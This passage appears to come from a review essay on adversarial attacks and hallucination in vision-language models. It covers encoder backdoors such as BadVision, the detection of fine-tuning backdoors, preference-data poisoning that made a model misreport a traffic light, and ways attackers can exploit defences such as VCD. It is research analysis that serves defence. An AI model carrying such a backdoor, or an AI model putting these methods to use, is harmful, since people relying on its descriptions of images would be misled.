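$$\mathcal{L}_{e} = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_i \in X} \cos\big(f'(x_i + \Delta),\ f(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ the altered one, $\Delta$ the trigger and $X$ a set of ordinary images. Other terms keep the encoder's behaviour on clean images unchanged. Optimising the trigger first reduces how much the weights need to change, which makes the backdoor harder to detect.

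The attacker does not alter the language model or need to know which one the developer will use. The complete system still describes the target image in fluent, varied sentences and stays consistent over several questions. Liu and Zhang report a success rate above 99%. Evidently, an unaltered language model can produce a detailed false description when it receives the right features, even though its prior for the false content has not increased.

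BadVision also uses one trigger and one target for every image. If success depended on the target fitting the scene, the attack should fail on many unrelated photographs, but it succeeds more than 99% of the time. However, the attack changes the encoder's weights, so it shows only that false features are enough to cause hallucination. It doesn't show that a small perturbation can create those features in an unmodified encoder.

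TokRA fills that gap because it did not change Qwen3-VL's weights. Its results are also evidence against the prior. The question about the main object was the same for every image, so without an image the model would have given the same distribution of answers every time. That single distribution cannot explain why the model named the attacker's target in each case, because the targets varied widely. Some were only distantly related to the photograph, and the rest of the scene can hardly have suggested so many different targets. The information about the target must have come from the perturbation.

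The language model still shapes the wording, and in semantic fusion its prior may affect how the source and target fit together, but these are much smaller roles than supplying the false object.

### Backdoors that strengthen the prior

A different kind of backdoor does seem to involve priors. In *HalluProbe*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned on poisoned examples, which paired images containing a trigger with text containing a chosen word such as "dog". They argue that repeated training on this word raises its prior probability even when the trigger is absent. The effect normally doesn't show on clear images, because the visual evidence is strong enough to prevent a false "dog".

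To expose it, HalluProbe reverses VCD. It strengthens the scores from a noisy image $x'$ and subtracts those from the clean one:

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = (1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x', q) - \lambda\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x, q)$$

Under reversed decoding, a poisoned model described a skier in mid-air as a dog skiing and a tennis player as a dog with a racket, although neither picture had a trigger. HalluProbe collects the words that appear under reversed decoding but not under VCD across 100 ordinary photographs. If one word appears much more often than the next most common one, it classifies the model as backdoored.

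Guo and colleagues tested three models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, against six backdoor attacks. For each of the 18 combinations, they tested 24 poisoned and 24 clean versions of the model, and the method classified between 87.5% and 97.9% of them correctly. Removing the reversed decoding lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 60.4% for one attack on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, so detection depends mostly on the words that emerge under noise.

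The finding is good evidence that poisoned fine-tuning leaves the model with a general preference for the attacker's word. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the trigger is present, because the model may then produce "dog" through a direct association between the trigger and the word. The finding does not apply to perturbation attacks on an unmodified model, because they leave its weights, and therefore its priors, unchanged.

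The findings of BadVision and HalluProbe are consistent because they concern changes to different parts of a model. HalluProbe was tested on six attacks, but BadVision was not among them. Adding it would help show whether HalluProbe works only by detecting a stronger language prior. If so, it should miss a backdoor that leaves the language model untouched.

### Signs of natural and induced errors inside a model

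If attacks worked by triggering the same process as natural hallucination, the two kinds of error might look alike inside the model. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. It distinguishes uncertainty caused by conflict, meaning strong evidence both for and against an answer, from uncertainty caused by ignorance, meaning little evidence at all.

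Their method examines the last step before the model chooses a token, where it computes each token's score as a weighted sum of internal features. Huang and colleagues treat every feature as a piece of evidence for or against each token. With $\eta_j^+$ for the share of support that goes to token $j$, $\eta_j^-$ for the degree of opposition to it and $e_j^-$ for the total weight of the opposing evidence,

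$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+\,\eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j \exp(-e_j^-)$$

Conflict is high when the same token has both strong support and strong opposition. Ignorance is high when the model has little evidence to rule tokens out. The method averages each value over the tokens of an answer.

Huang and colleagues then tested how well each value separates wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

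| Model | Natural, conflict | Natural, ignorance | Adversarial, conflict | Adversarial, ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.921 | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.802 | 0.591 | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.611 | 0.768 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| MoF-7B | 0.855 | 0.553 | 0.868 | 0.999 |
| Average | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.836 | 0.861 |

On average, conflict is a better sign of natural hallucination than ignorance is, while both indicate errors on adversarial images. In certain layers, adversarial images were also the easiest of the study's four problem types to tell apart from the others. These differences count against a common cause for natural and adversarial errors.

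The difference is less certain than it appears from the averages. For InternVL2.5-8B, ignorance was the better sign of natural hallucination, and the advantage of ignorance on adversarial images comes from two of the four models. The test also used multiple-choice questions for natural hallucination but yes-or-no questions for adversarial images, and this difference in format alone may have changed the uncertainty.

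Another limitation is that the adversarial images came from two general-purpose attacks, ANDA and PGN, not attacks designed to make a model report particular content. High ignorance may be a reaction to unusual pixels, since it was also the better indicator of errors on images outside the models' normal range, with an average of 0.948. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on optimisation.

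In the same study, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny answered 20.8% of the adversarial questions correctly and MoF-7B answered 23.6%. A model that had lost its visual evidence and was relying on its prior would score about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The much lower scores suggest that the perturbations pushed the models towards wrong answers rather than only weakening the visual evidence, unless the set was unbalanced or contained mainly images on which the attacks had already worked.

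### Which attacks depend on priors

Attacks that copy the features of a target image do not need language priors to supply the false content. TokRA, the attack on Janus and the BadVision backdoor are all of this kind. ADVEDM-A probably is too, although priors about what appears on a road may have improved its results on driving.

An output-space attack on a yes-or-no question may need neither a prior about objects nor false visual features, since it can succeed by making one word more likely. It can still benefit from a prior, which is why it is easier to make a model falsely report a fork in an image of a laid table than in an image of a beach.

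Language priors could matter most when the attacker does not specify any false content. The attention-sink attack produced details that a language model might add by itself, such as an audience, although the attack's pattern of transfer suggests that damaged features also play a part. The objects that models hallucinate after a concealment attack could come from either the prior or distorted features.

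For untargeted attacks, researchers could start with data they already have by listing the objects the model mentions only after the attack and counting how many often occur with the objects actually in the picture, as Li and colleagues did for natural hallucination. They would need the same count for errors on clean images and on images with random noise. If the new objects were no more typical of the scene than objects drawn at random in proportion to how common they are, the co-occurrence prior would be a poor explanation.

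Targeted attacks allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher could take photographs of laid tables and of beaches, none containing a fork or a surfboard, and attack each photograph twice with the same budget and number of steps, once to make the model report a fork and once to make it report a surfboard. Because each object fits only one of the two scenes, the comparison would not depend on one object being easier to add in general.

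The result to compare is the change in the log-odds of "yes", not the success rate:

$$G(c, x) = \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{yes} \mid x+\delta, q_c) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, q_c)$$

Here $q_c$ is the question about object $c$, and $\mathrm{logit}\,P$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. In the earlier example, the fork's log-odds started at −0.2 on the laid table and −6.9 on the beach. If the attack added 4 in both scenes, they would rise to 3.8 (a probability of 98%) on the table and −2.9 (5%) on the beach. The attack would succeed only on the table, even though the perturbation changed the log-odds equally in both scenes. Such an attack benefits from the prior without needing it. If it needed the prior, $G$ would be large for objects that fit the scene and close to zero for those that don't.

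The experiment should use both a feature-matching attack and an output-space attack, because the results may differ. It should also include a question about an unrelated object, to detect a general shift towards "yes". The encoder's features should be measured too, because a laid table already contains cutlery-like shapes and metallic surfaces, so a fork might be easier to add there for purely visual reasons. If the features moved equally far towards a fork in both scenes but the model's answer changed more for the table, the difference would have to arise after the encoder.

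## Whether hallucination reduction makes a model harder to attack

Most methods for reducing natural hallucination weaken the language prior or make the model rely more on the image. If an attack puts its false content into the pixels, these methods may offer little protection, and some could make the attack more effective. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran their attention-sink attack on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 with and without such methods.

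### Five methods under attack

Three of the methods intervene while the model writes or after it has finished, and two retrain the model:

- VCD subtracts the scores that the model gives a noisy copy of the image.
- OPERA looks for the vertical stripe of an attention sink during beam search and lowers the scores of continuations that show one.
- LURE passes the finished description to a second model, which was trained to find and rewrite doubtful objects.
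- Less is More fine-tunes the model to end its description sooner, before it runs out of things it can see.
- LRV-Instruction fine-tunes the model on examples that include false premises, so that it learns to reject them.

The table gives the average percentage of sentences that contain a hallucination. It includes the unprotected models under all three decoding methods because the decoding method also affects the rate.

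| Model and method | Clean | Attack, 8/255 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, beam search | 59.62 | 65.07 | 5.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding | 45.17 | 53.04 | 7.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5, nucleus sampling | 48.03 | 55.67 | 7.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with VCD | 51.38 | 62.42 | 11.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | 50.27 | 55.86 | 5.59 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with Less is More | 43.74 | 52.77 | 9.03 |
| MiniGPT-4, beam search | 58.13 | 64.59 | 6.46 |
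| MiniGPT-4, greedy decoding | 54.42 | 57.38 | 2.96 |
| MiniGPT-4, nucleus sampling | 54.00 | 61.27 | 7.27 |
| MiniGPT-4 with OPERA | 43.71 | 59.03 | 15.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 with LRV-Instruction | 67.19 | 71.43 | 4.24 |
| MiniGPT-4 with LURE | 48.57 | 59.97 | 11.40 |

The attack increased hallucination more in five of the six protected cases than in the unprotected beam search baseline. In those five cases, the protected model still hallucinated less under attack than the baseline did. LRV-Instruction on MiniGPT-4 was the exception in both comparisons.

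These two findings are compatible. Let $h$ be the clean rate and $a$ the attacked rate, with the subscript 0 for the unprotected model and $m$ for the model with a method in place. Then

$$(a_m - h_m) - (a_0 - h_0) = (h_0 - h_m) - (a_0 - a_m)$$

The left side is the extra increase that the attack causes when the method is in place. The right side is the method's benefit on clean images minus its benefit on attacked ones. A larger increase therefore means the method helps less on attacked images than on clean ones. The method does harm only if $a_m$ is higher than $a_0$.

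The difference is clearest for OPERA on MiniGPT-4. OPERA lowered the hallucination rate by 14.4 points on clean images but by only 5.6 points on images attacked at 8/255. At 5/255, the rate with OPERA was 60.78%, which was 17 points higher than on clean images and almost the same as the unprotected model's 61.02%.

A model with a low clean rate also has a larger share of accurate sentences that the attack can spoil, so dividing the increase by the share that were accurate on the clean image makes the comparison fairer. By this measure, the attack spoiled 27% of the accurate sentences from MiniGPT-4 with OPERA, compared with 15% without it. For LLaVA-1.5, the unprotected model lost 13–15% under the three decoding methods. The figure was only slightly higher with Less is More, at 16%, and was 11% with OPERA.

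Chance could explain most of the remaining differences. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for this attack, each increase has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between two increases has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Only OPERA on MiniGPT-4 is clearly beyond that, with an increase 8.9 points larger than the unprotected model's. But its increases at 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255 are all measured from the same clean rate, so an unusually low clean rate would inflate all three.

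Wang and colleagues did not test the methods on images with random noise. This matters most for MiniGPT-4, because noise at 2/255 raised its hallucination rate by 5.2 points with beam search alone, and OPERA also uses beam search. OPERA's benefit on that model might disappear after any small change to the pixels, optimised or not.

### The claim that the attack cancels the methods

On LLaVA-1.5, the attack by Wang and colleagues did not return the hallucination rate to its undefended level for two of the three methods, at least compared with their main baseline, beam search. This contradicts their conclusion that the attack broke every method and restored that level. The unprotected model hallucinated in 59.62% of its sentences on clean images. Under the strongest attack, the rate reached only 55.86% with OPERA and 52.77% with Less is More. With VCD it reached 62.42%, above the clean baseline,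 but the share of hallucinated words, the paper's other measure, was still lower with VCD under attack (64.95%) than for the unprotected model on clean images (71.68%).

The claim fits MiniGPT-4 better. Under attack, its sentence-level hallucination rates with OPERA and LURE rose slightly above 58.13%, the rate for the unprotected model on clean images.

Wang and colleagues give the example of LRV-Instruction, with 75.54% hallucinated words under attack. But MiniGPT-4 with LRV-Instruction already had 70.82% on clean images, compared with 62.77% for the original model. The method had made hallucination worse even before the attack, so there was no benefit for the attack to cancel.

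### Decoding settings and the attacker's knowledge

Wang and colleagues ran each method with its default parameters but do not state which decoding method each used. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *SHIELD* that VCD normally picks tokens by random sampling, while OPERA uses beam search. If Wang and colleagues used these defaults, beam search is the right baseline for OPERA but not for VCD.

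VCD appears harmful when compared with nucleus sampling, the closest available match. It raised LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 48.03% to 51.38% on clean images and from 55.67% to 62.42% on attacked ones. The match may not be exact because sampling settings vary, but whether VCD appears to protect LLaVA-1.5 depends on the baseline used.

Less is More is less sensitive to the choice of decoding method. Its rates on LLaVA-1.5 were lower than the unprotected model's under every decoding method, although against greedy decoding the advantage at 8/255 was only 0.3 points. The published results for these methods don't include response lengths. A model that stops earlier may hallucinate less only because it omits the last few sentences, which tend to be the least accurate.

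Wang and colleagues also do not report whether they recomputed the attack for each method. VCD and OPERA change the decoding but not the model's weights, so an image computed on the original model still targets the right network but does not account for the changed decoding. Less is More and LRV-Instruction change the weights. Unless Wang and colleagues computed new images on the fine-tuned models, the results for these two methods measure how well the attack transfers from the original model to the fine-tuned one. LURE uses a second model, which the attack's losses do not include.

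An attacker who knows about the hallucination-reduction method can include it in the optimisation and should usually do at least as well as one who doesn't. The attacked rates in the table are therefore better read as a method's performance against an attacker who ignores it.

OPERA's results also bear on the earlier question of whether sinks cause the errors. The attack works by creating sinks, and OPERA penalises sinks directly, so it should weaken the attack more than other methods do. But on LLaVA-1.5, the attack increased hallucination by the same amount with OPERA as without it, and on MiniGPT-4 the increase was more than twice as large with OPERA. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA recognises only naturally occurring sinks. It is at least as likely that something other than sinks causes many of the errors.

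### Stopping before the first sink

Ending each response just before its first sink, the defence that Wang and colleagues designed for their own attack, did not stop the attack from working. It is also expensive. On clean images, InstructBLIP's descriptions shrank from 103 words to 47 and MiniGPT-4's from 80 to 51. Their quality scores, as judged by GPT-4, fell by 35% and 27%. (The paper's text gives a loss of 63.67%, which does not match the scores in its own table.)

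On images attacked at 8/255, early stopping reduced InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated words from 78.1% to 70.0%, while MiniGPT-4's share barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.9%. Early stopping also reduced the number of accurate words in each description, from about 22 to 14 for InstructBLIP and from about 32 to 21 for MiniGPT-4. A user would see fewer false statements in total, mainly because the descriptions were shorter.

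### How relying on the image can help the attacker

VCD boosts whatever depends on the image. On an attacked image, that includes the false content.

Suppose a model answers a question about an absent object. As before, $d$ and $d'$ are the log-odds of "yes" on the clean image and on VCD's noisy copy. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which an attack raises $d$. Assume that VCD's heavy noise wipes out the perturbation, so that $d'$ stays the same. With VCD at strength $\alpha$, the log-odds on the attacked image are

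$$(1+\alpha)(d+\Delta) - \alpha d'$$

The attack's effect has grown from $\Delta$ to $(1+\alpha)\Delta$, which is double at the usual setting of $\alpha = 1$. This alone does not make the answer easier to flip, because VCD also moves the starting point. The answer becomes "yes" when

$$\Delta > -d + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d'$$

Without VCD, the condition is $\Delta > -d$. Whether VCD helps the attacker therefore depends on the sign of $d'$, which indicates what the model would answer about the noisy copy.

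If an object has $d = -3$, an attack on the plain model has to add more than 3. With VCD, the attack needs to add more than 2 if the model also leans towards "no" on the noisy copy, with $d' = -2$, but more than 3.5 if the noise makes it lean towards "yes", with $d' = 1$. VCD should therefore make it harder to induce false reports of objects that the model's prior favours, and easier to induce false reports of objects that it disfavours. A targeted attacker can choose a disfavoured object, such as a giraffe in a dining room, which would be easier to induce with VCD than without it.

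The same formula applies to NoLan, which subtracts the scores for the question alone. For NoLan, the formula needs no assumption about noise, because changing the pixels cannot affect scores computed without the image.

VCD had the largest increase of the three methods on LLaVA-1.5, which fits this account. But the attention-sink attack is a poor test of it, because the attack has no chosen target and affects whole descriptions. A better test would measure how much $\Delta$ a targeted attack needs with and without VCD, for both expected and unexpected objects.

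### SHIELD and the encoder's weaknesses

SHIELD, a method for reducing natural hallucination, uses an adversarial attack as one of its steps. Huang and colleagues trace hallucination to three faults in the vision encoder: it gives too much weight to common visual patterns, it finds common objects even in meaningless images, and small perturbations disturb its features.

The evidence for the second fault comes from an experiment on LLaVA-1.5 by Huang and colleagues. They showed the model an image of pure noise and asked ten times whether it contained each of 15 types of object. The model answered "yes" all ten times for a person and eight times for skis. They then used a real image but replaced its visual tokens with noise, which removed the encoder's contribution. With this input, the model never answered "yes" for a person and did so once for skis. This suggests that the false person came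 from the encoder and not from the language prior alone. However, ten questions per object is a small sample, and random tokens may be unlike any the language model was trained on.

Huang and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5, and its F1 on POPE dropped sharply within a few steps. This shows that the encoder is fragile, but not that this fragility causes errors on ordinary photographs, which aren't optimised to mislead it.

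SHIELD corrects each fault in turn, without retraining the model:

1. The model writes a caption, and SHIELD strengthens the visual tokens that match the caption's words.
2. It runs 32 noise images through the encoder and subtracts their average features from those of the real image.
3. It computes a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the image match its caption less, by minimising $\cos\big(E(x+\delta),\ E_t(\text{caption})\big)$ over 30 steps, where $E$ and $E_t$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. It then uses this perturbed image where VCD would use a noisy one, with $\alpha = 2$.

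An ablation on LLaVA-1.5 adds the method's parts one at a time and measures the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image. The truncation rule discards unlikely tokens, as in VCD.

| Version | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 48.8% |
| Truncation rule only | 50.2% |
| Adding the adversarial contrast (step 3) | 46.4% |
| Adding token strengthening (step 1) | 40.4% |
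| Adding noise subtraction (step 2) | 36.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the two steps that don't involve attacks. Without them, the adversarial contrast reached 46.4%, while VCD, which uses ordinary noise, reached 46.8% in the same paper. If encoder fragility were a main cause of natural hallucination, an optimised perturbation should have done clearly better than noise. However, the order of the steps may affect these figures, and the two methods used different settings.

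SHIELD achieved its result without making the captions less informative. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures coverage, it raised the share of annotated objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 41.3% to 46.1%. The benefit is smaller on newer models. On POPE's adversarial version, SHIELD raised Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 only from 85.8% to 86.6%.

Huang and colleagues also report that LLaVA-1.5 lost much less accuracy on POPE with SHIELD than without it as the number of attack steps grew. This is the most encouraging sign that a method for reducing natural hallucination can also protect against attacks. However, they show the result only as a graph and do not state whether the attack took SHIELD into account. If the perturbations were computed on the model without SHIELD, the result would be weak evidence of protection against an attacker who knows SHIELD is in use.

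An attack that replaces the scene in the encoder's representation could cause SHIELD's first step to reinforce the false object. SHIELD captions the image it receives, so if the attack makes the encoder represent a dog as a cat, the caption will mention a cat. Huang and colleagues argue that a false object in the caption does no harm, because no visual token will match it. Their test, in which mild noise introduced plausible errors into the captions, supports this for natural mistakes. But a representation-space attack creates visual tokens that would match. SHIELD would then strengthen the cat-like tokens, and its contrast step would favour the cat further by subtracting the scores of an image in which the cat is weaker.

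SHIELD at least preserves performance on clean images, which is harder to do by changing the encoder. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing CLIP with one encoder trained to resist attacks lowered average F1 on POPE from 86.4% to 77.1%.

### Noise that makes answers more accurate

Small optimised changes to an image can also make a model's answers more accurate. *Poison as Cure* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes visual adversarial perturbation (VAP), a method that adds such changes before the model answers.

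VAP does not know the correct answer, so it optimises for signs that an answer depends on the image. Let $r(x,q)$ be the CLIP text vector of the model's answer to question $q$, $\varnothing$ an empty prompt, $\bar{x}$ a heavily noised copy of the image and $s$ a measure of similarity. The method looks for a perturbation that makes this sum large:

$$w_1\, s\big(r(x+\delta,q),\, r(x+\delta,\varnothing)\big) - w_2\, s\big(r(x+\delta,q),\, r(\bar{x},\varnothing)\big) - w_3\, s\big(r(x+\delta,\varnothing),\, r(\bar{x},\varnothing)\big)$$

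The first term rewards answers that agree with the model's free-form description of the image. The other two penalise answers and descriptions that resemble what the model writes about the noisy copy, where it presumably relies on its prior.

The optimisation needs no access to the model's weights. It estimates the gradient by trying $N = 10$ random changes $\gamma_n$ to the image and comparing the resulting losses:

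$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{N\beta}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\beta\gamma_n) - \mathcal{L}(x)\big]\,\gamma_n$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the trial changes. A black-box attacker could use the same estimate with a different loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested VAP on eight models, including LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, with a budget of 2 (apparently 2/255). VAP raised every model's F1 on POPE's adversarial version, by 0.42 to 2.09 points. Gaussian noise of the same strength did worse on all eight, so the gain comes from the optimisation. When the models wrote short captions for 1,000 photographs, VAP reduced the number of captions that mentioned an absent object by between one and nine, depending on the model and prompt. The benefit shrank at larger budgets, and for InternVL2 it had disappeared by 16.

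These improvements are tiny compared with the damage attacks can do at similar budgets. At 4/255, VMA made four models deny nearly every present object. The comparison is not entirely fair, since VMA uses exact gradients and has a known target, while VAP uses rough gradient estimates and has an indirect goal. But an attacker usually has the advantage, because a chosen answer is easier to optimise for than an unknown correct one.

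The main experiments do not test VAP on attacked images. If a representation-space attack has changed the model's answers and its free description in the same way, the two already agree, and VAP's first term gives no reason to correct either. The other terms could make the answers worse, because heavy noise may erase the attack. The model's description of the noisy copy would then be closer to the truth, and VAP would push the answer away from it.

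The scores in *Poison as Cure* also offer a rough check on SHIELD. Zhang and colleagues measured an F1 of 81.8% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's adversarial version, while Huang and colleagues measured 77.5% with random sampling and 83.6% with SHIELD. The two groups may have used different photographs, but about two thirds of SHIELD's 6.1-point gain might reflect a weak baseline. SHIELD's truncation rule could account for some of the gain, since it drops the less likely answer whenever the model is at least 74% sure of the other, which removes many random mistakes.

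### Training against misleading text

*PerturboLLaVA* (2025) presents a training method that perturbs the text instead of the image. For about 160,000 questions in LLaVA-1.5's training data, GPT-4o wrote a plausible passage that points to the wrong answer. Before a question about a green banana, for example, the model might read that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The model is still trained to give the correct answer, "green", and is not trained to produce the misleading passage, so it can do well only by checking the picture.

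According to *PerturboLLaVA*, the resulting model writes more accurate captions and performs better on general benchmarks. Unlike VCD, which doubles the computation needed to produce an answer, the method adds none after training.

This training should help most with attacks on the text, such as the misleading prompts in Hallu-PI. It does not prepare a model for false visual features, because the image is always correct in its examples. It trains the model to rely on the image when image and text disagree. That is a mistake when the image has been attacked, and a user who wrote "this is a photograph of my dog" might find it harder to correct a model that identifies the animal as a cat. This fits the experiments in *Attention Hijacking*, where forcing InternVL-2.5 to attend more to the image made the attacker's answer persist over more questions.

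One could measure this drawback by attacking LLaVA-1.5 and PerturboLLaVA separately, with the same images, targets and budget, and then adding a true sentence about the picture to the prompt. If PerturboLLaVA ignored the true sentence more often than LLaVA-1.5, its training would have made the attack harder to correct.

### Preference training

Many developers reduce hallucination by training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the vision-language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second model and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Huang and colleagues found that an RLHF version of LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 43.6% of its captions, compared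 with 48.8% for the original.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study comparing how a model responds to adversarial images before and after DPO or RLHF training. Whether preference training makes a model easier or harder to attack is therefore an open question.

Reducing hallucination may do little to protect a model from attack. Preference pairs usually contrast an accurate answer with a typical mistake, so the model learns to avoid typical mistakes, but an attacker can choose an object that appears in none of the pairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P²-DPO*, also criticise existing pairs as "vision-agnostic", meaning that they do not target what the model fails to perceive. In their method, the model generates its own pairs aimed at these failures, and they report that the trained model copes better with degraded images. However, a model that copes with degraded images can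 still be vulnerable to attack. In Hallu-PI, noise and blur hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate, yet the same model is easy to mislead with optimised perturbations.

*Poison as Cure* tested eight models, including InternVL2 and InternVL2-MPO, a version with additional preference training. On POPE's adversarial version, InternVL2-MPO started with a higher F1 (85.6% versus 80.7%), but the optimised noise improved both models by about two points. Preference training did not appear to make the model less sensitive to small changes in the image. This is weak evidence about attacks, because the noise was designed to help and the two models may differ in other respects. The pair would be convenient for a proper test.

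*AdPO* (2025) uses preference optimisation specifically to make vision-language models more robust to attacks, so a positive result would not show that ordinary preference training against hallucination has the same effect.

Attackers can also exploit preference training. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack that adds poisoned examples to the preference data. In one case, Qwen3-VL-2B correctly reported a red traffic light before the training, but afterwards it reported a green one, "indicating that traffic may proceed". The photograph was unaltered, so this is not an adversarially induced hallucination in the sense used here, and a defence that examines images for perturbations would not detect it. The model still answered correctly about other photographs of the same kind, which would make the fault hard to notice in ordinary testing.

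## Whether training against attacks reduces hallucination

In most published results, models with attack-resistant encoders do much better on attacked images but somewhat worse on clean ones, so training against attacks does not appear to reduce natural hallucination. It could in principle, since an encoder with more stable features might represent ordinary photographs more reliably.

### Hardening the vision encoder

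Adversarial training of a whole vision-language model takes a lot of compute, so most defences retrain only the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 keeps its CLIP encoder unchanged during training, so a developer can later replace it with a hardened version. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to harden the encoder. Both fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet photographs. At each step, PGD searches for the image perturbation that most disrupts the current encoder's output, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that disruption.

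The older method, TeCoA, uses ImageNet's labels. Let $\phi(z)$ be the encoder's vector for an attacked image $z$, and $t_k$ the text vector for "A photo of" followed by the name of class $k$. For a photograph of class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z),\ t_y))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(\phi(z),\ t_k))}$$

The text vectors stay fixed during training, and the vector for an attacked image of a goldfish has to remain closer to the vector for "goldfish" than to those for the other class names. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this loss. It covers only ImageNet's classes, so the encoder can lose distinctions that other tasks need. It also uses cosine similarity, which does not measure vector length. If training doubled the length of every image vector, the loss would not change, but LLaVA's projector would receive inputs unlike those it was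 trained on.

FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the features of attacked images close to those that the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, gives the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{|z_i - x_i| \le \epsilon}\ \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert^2$$

The clean image is one of the allowed values of $z$, so a low loss also means that the features of clean images have hardly changed. The projector and language model therefore receive almost the same input as before and need no retraining. Fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

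The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder. The captions describe MSCOCO photographs, and the score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. In the targeted test, the attacker tried to make the model output one of six exact sentences, using 25 images for each sentence and 10,000 steps per image.

| Encoder and training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 4/255 | Targeted success at 4/255 | POPE F1, clean |
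|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 100% | 84.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 2.0% | 80.8 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 0% | 76.3 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 3.3% | 75.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 0% | 72.2 |

TeCoA and FARE stopped nearly all the targeted attacks but lowered F1 on POPE. Training with the larger perturbation budget lowered it further. Schlarmann and colleagues present reduced hallucination as an advantage of FARE, which is correct compared with TeCoA but not with ordinary CLIP.

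### Why fine detail may suffer

One possible cause is the training budget. Suppose two photographs of a table are identical except that one contains a faint fork in shadow, and no pixel value differs by more than 8/255. The image halfway between them is within 4/255 of both. With a budget of 4/255, FARE trains the encoder to give the halfway image the same features as each photograph. The encoder can't fully match both, so the fork becomes harder to detect.

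FARE's loss may also fail to protect details of small objects because $\phi$ returns one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 takes 576 patch vectors as input. Keeping the overall vector stable does not guarantee that each patch vector keeps its details.

Results from reading tests support this explanation. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) reports that switching from CLIP to FARE at 4/255 lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, from 42.9% to 31.0%. Accuracy fell only from 56.3% to 52.4% on OK-VQA, where questions depend more on outside knowledge.

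The training data probably matter as well. The same study tested two versions of a large encoder trained on a web-scale set of attacked images and their captions. One version had further adversarial training on ImageNet, and it scored 21.0% on clean TextVQA images. The version without the ImageNet stage scored 42.3%, almost as high as CLIP, and also did better under attack. An encoder can therefore resist attacks and still read text, so robustness does not require a large loss of detail.

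### Missed objects or invented ones

F1 counts denials as well as invented objects, and none of the scores here come with precision and recall to separate the two. A comparison of POPE's three versions gives some indication, because they share their questions about present objects. With $r$ for the share of present objects that the model confirms and $f$ for its false-yes rate,

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r+f}$$

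Only $f$ can change between versions. In *Robust CLIP*, replacing CLIP with FARE at 4/255 lowered F1 by 8.1 points on the random and popular versions and by 8.6 on the adversarial one. One would expect such similar drops if the model simply missed more objects.

For example, suppose LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary CLIP confirms 78% of present objects. Its F1 scores then imply false-yes rates of about 4% on the random version and 11% on the adversarial one. If it confirmed only 66% of present objects and its false-yes rates stayed the same, its F1 scores would be 77.8 and 74.6. FARE's actual scores were 77.8 and 74.0.

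Missed objects are the simpler explanation for these scores, but other combinations of errors also fit. A model that confirmed 90% of present objects and falsely reported 41% of randomly chosen absent ones would also score 77.8 on the random version, though that would be a dramatic change in behaviour. If the simpler explanation is right, FARE mostly makes the model overlook objects rather than invent them.

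### Encoders trained on attacks from the start

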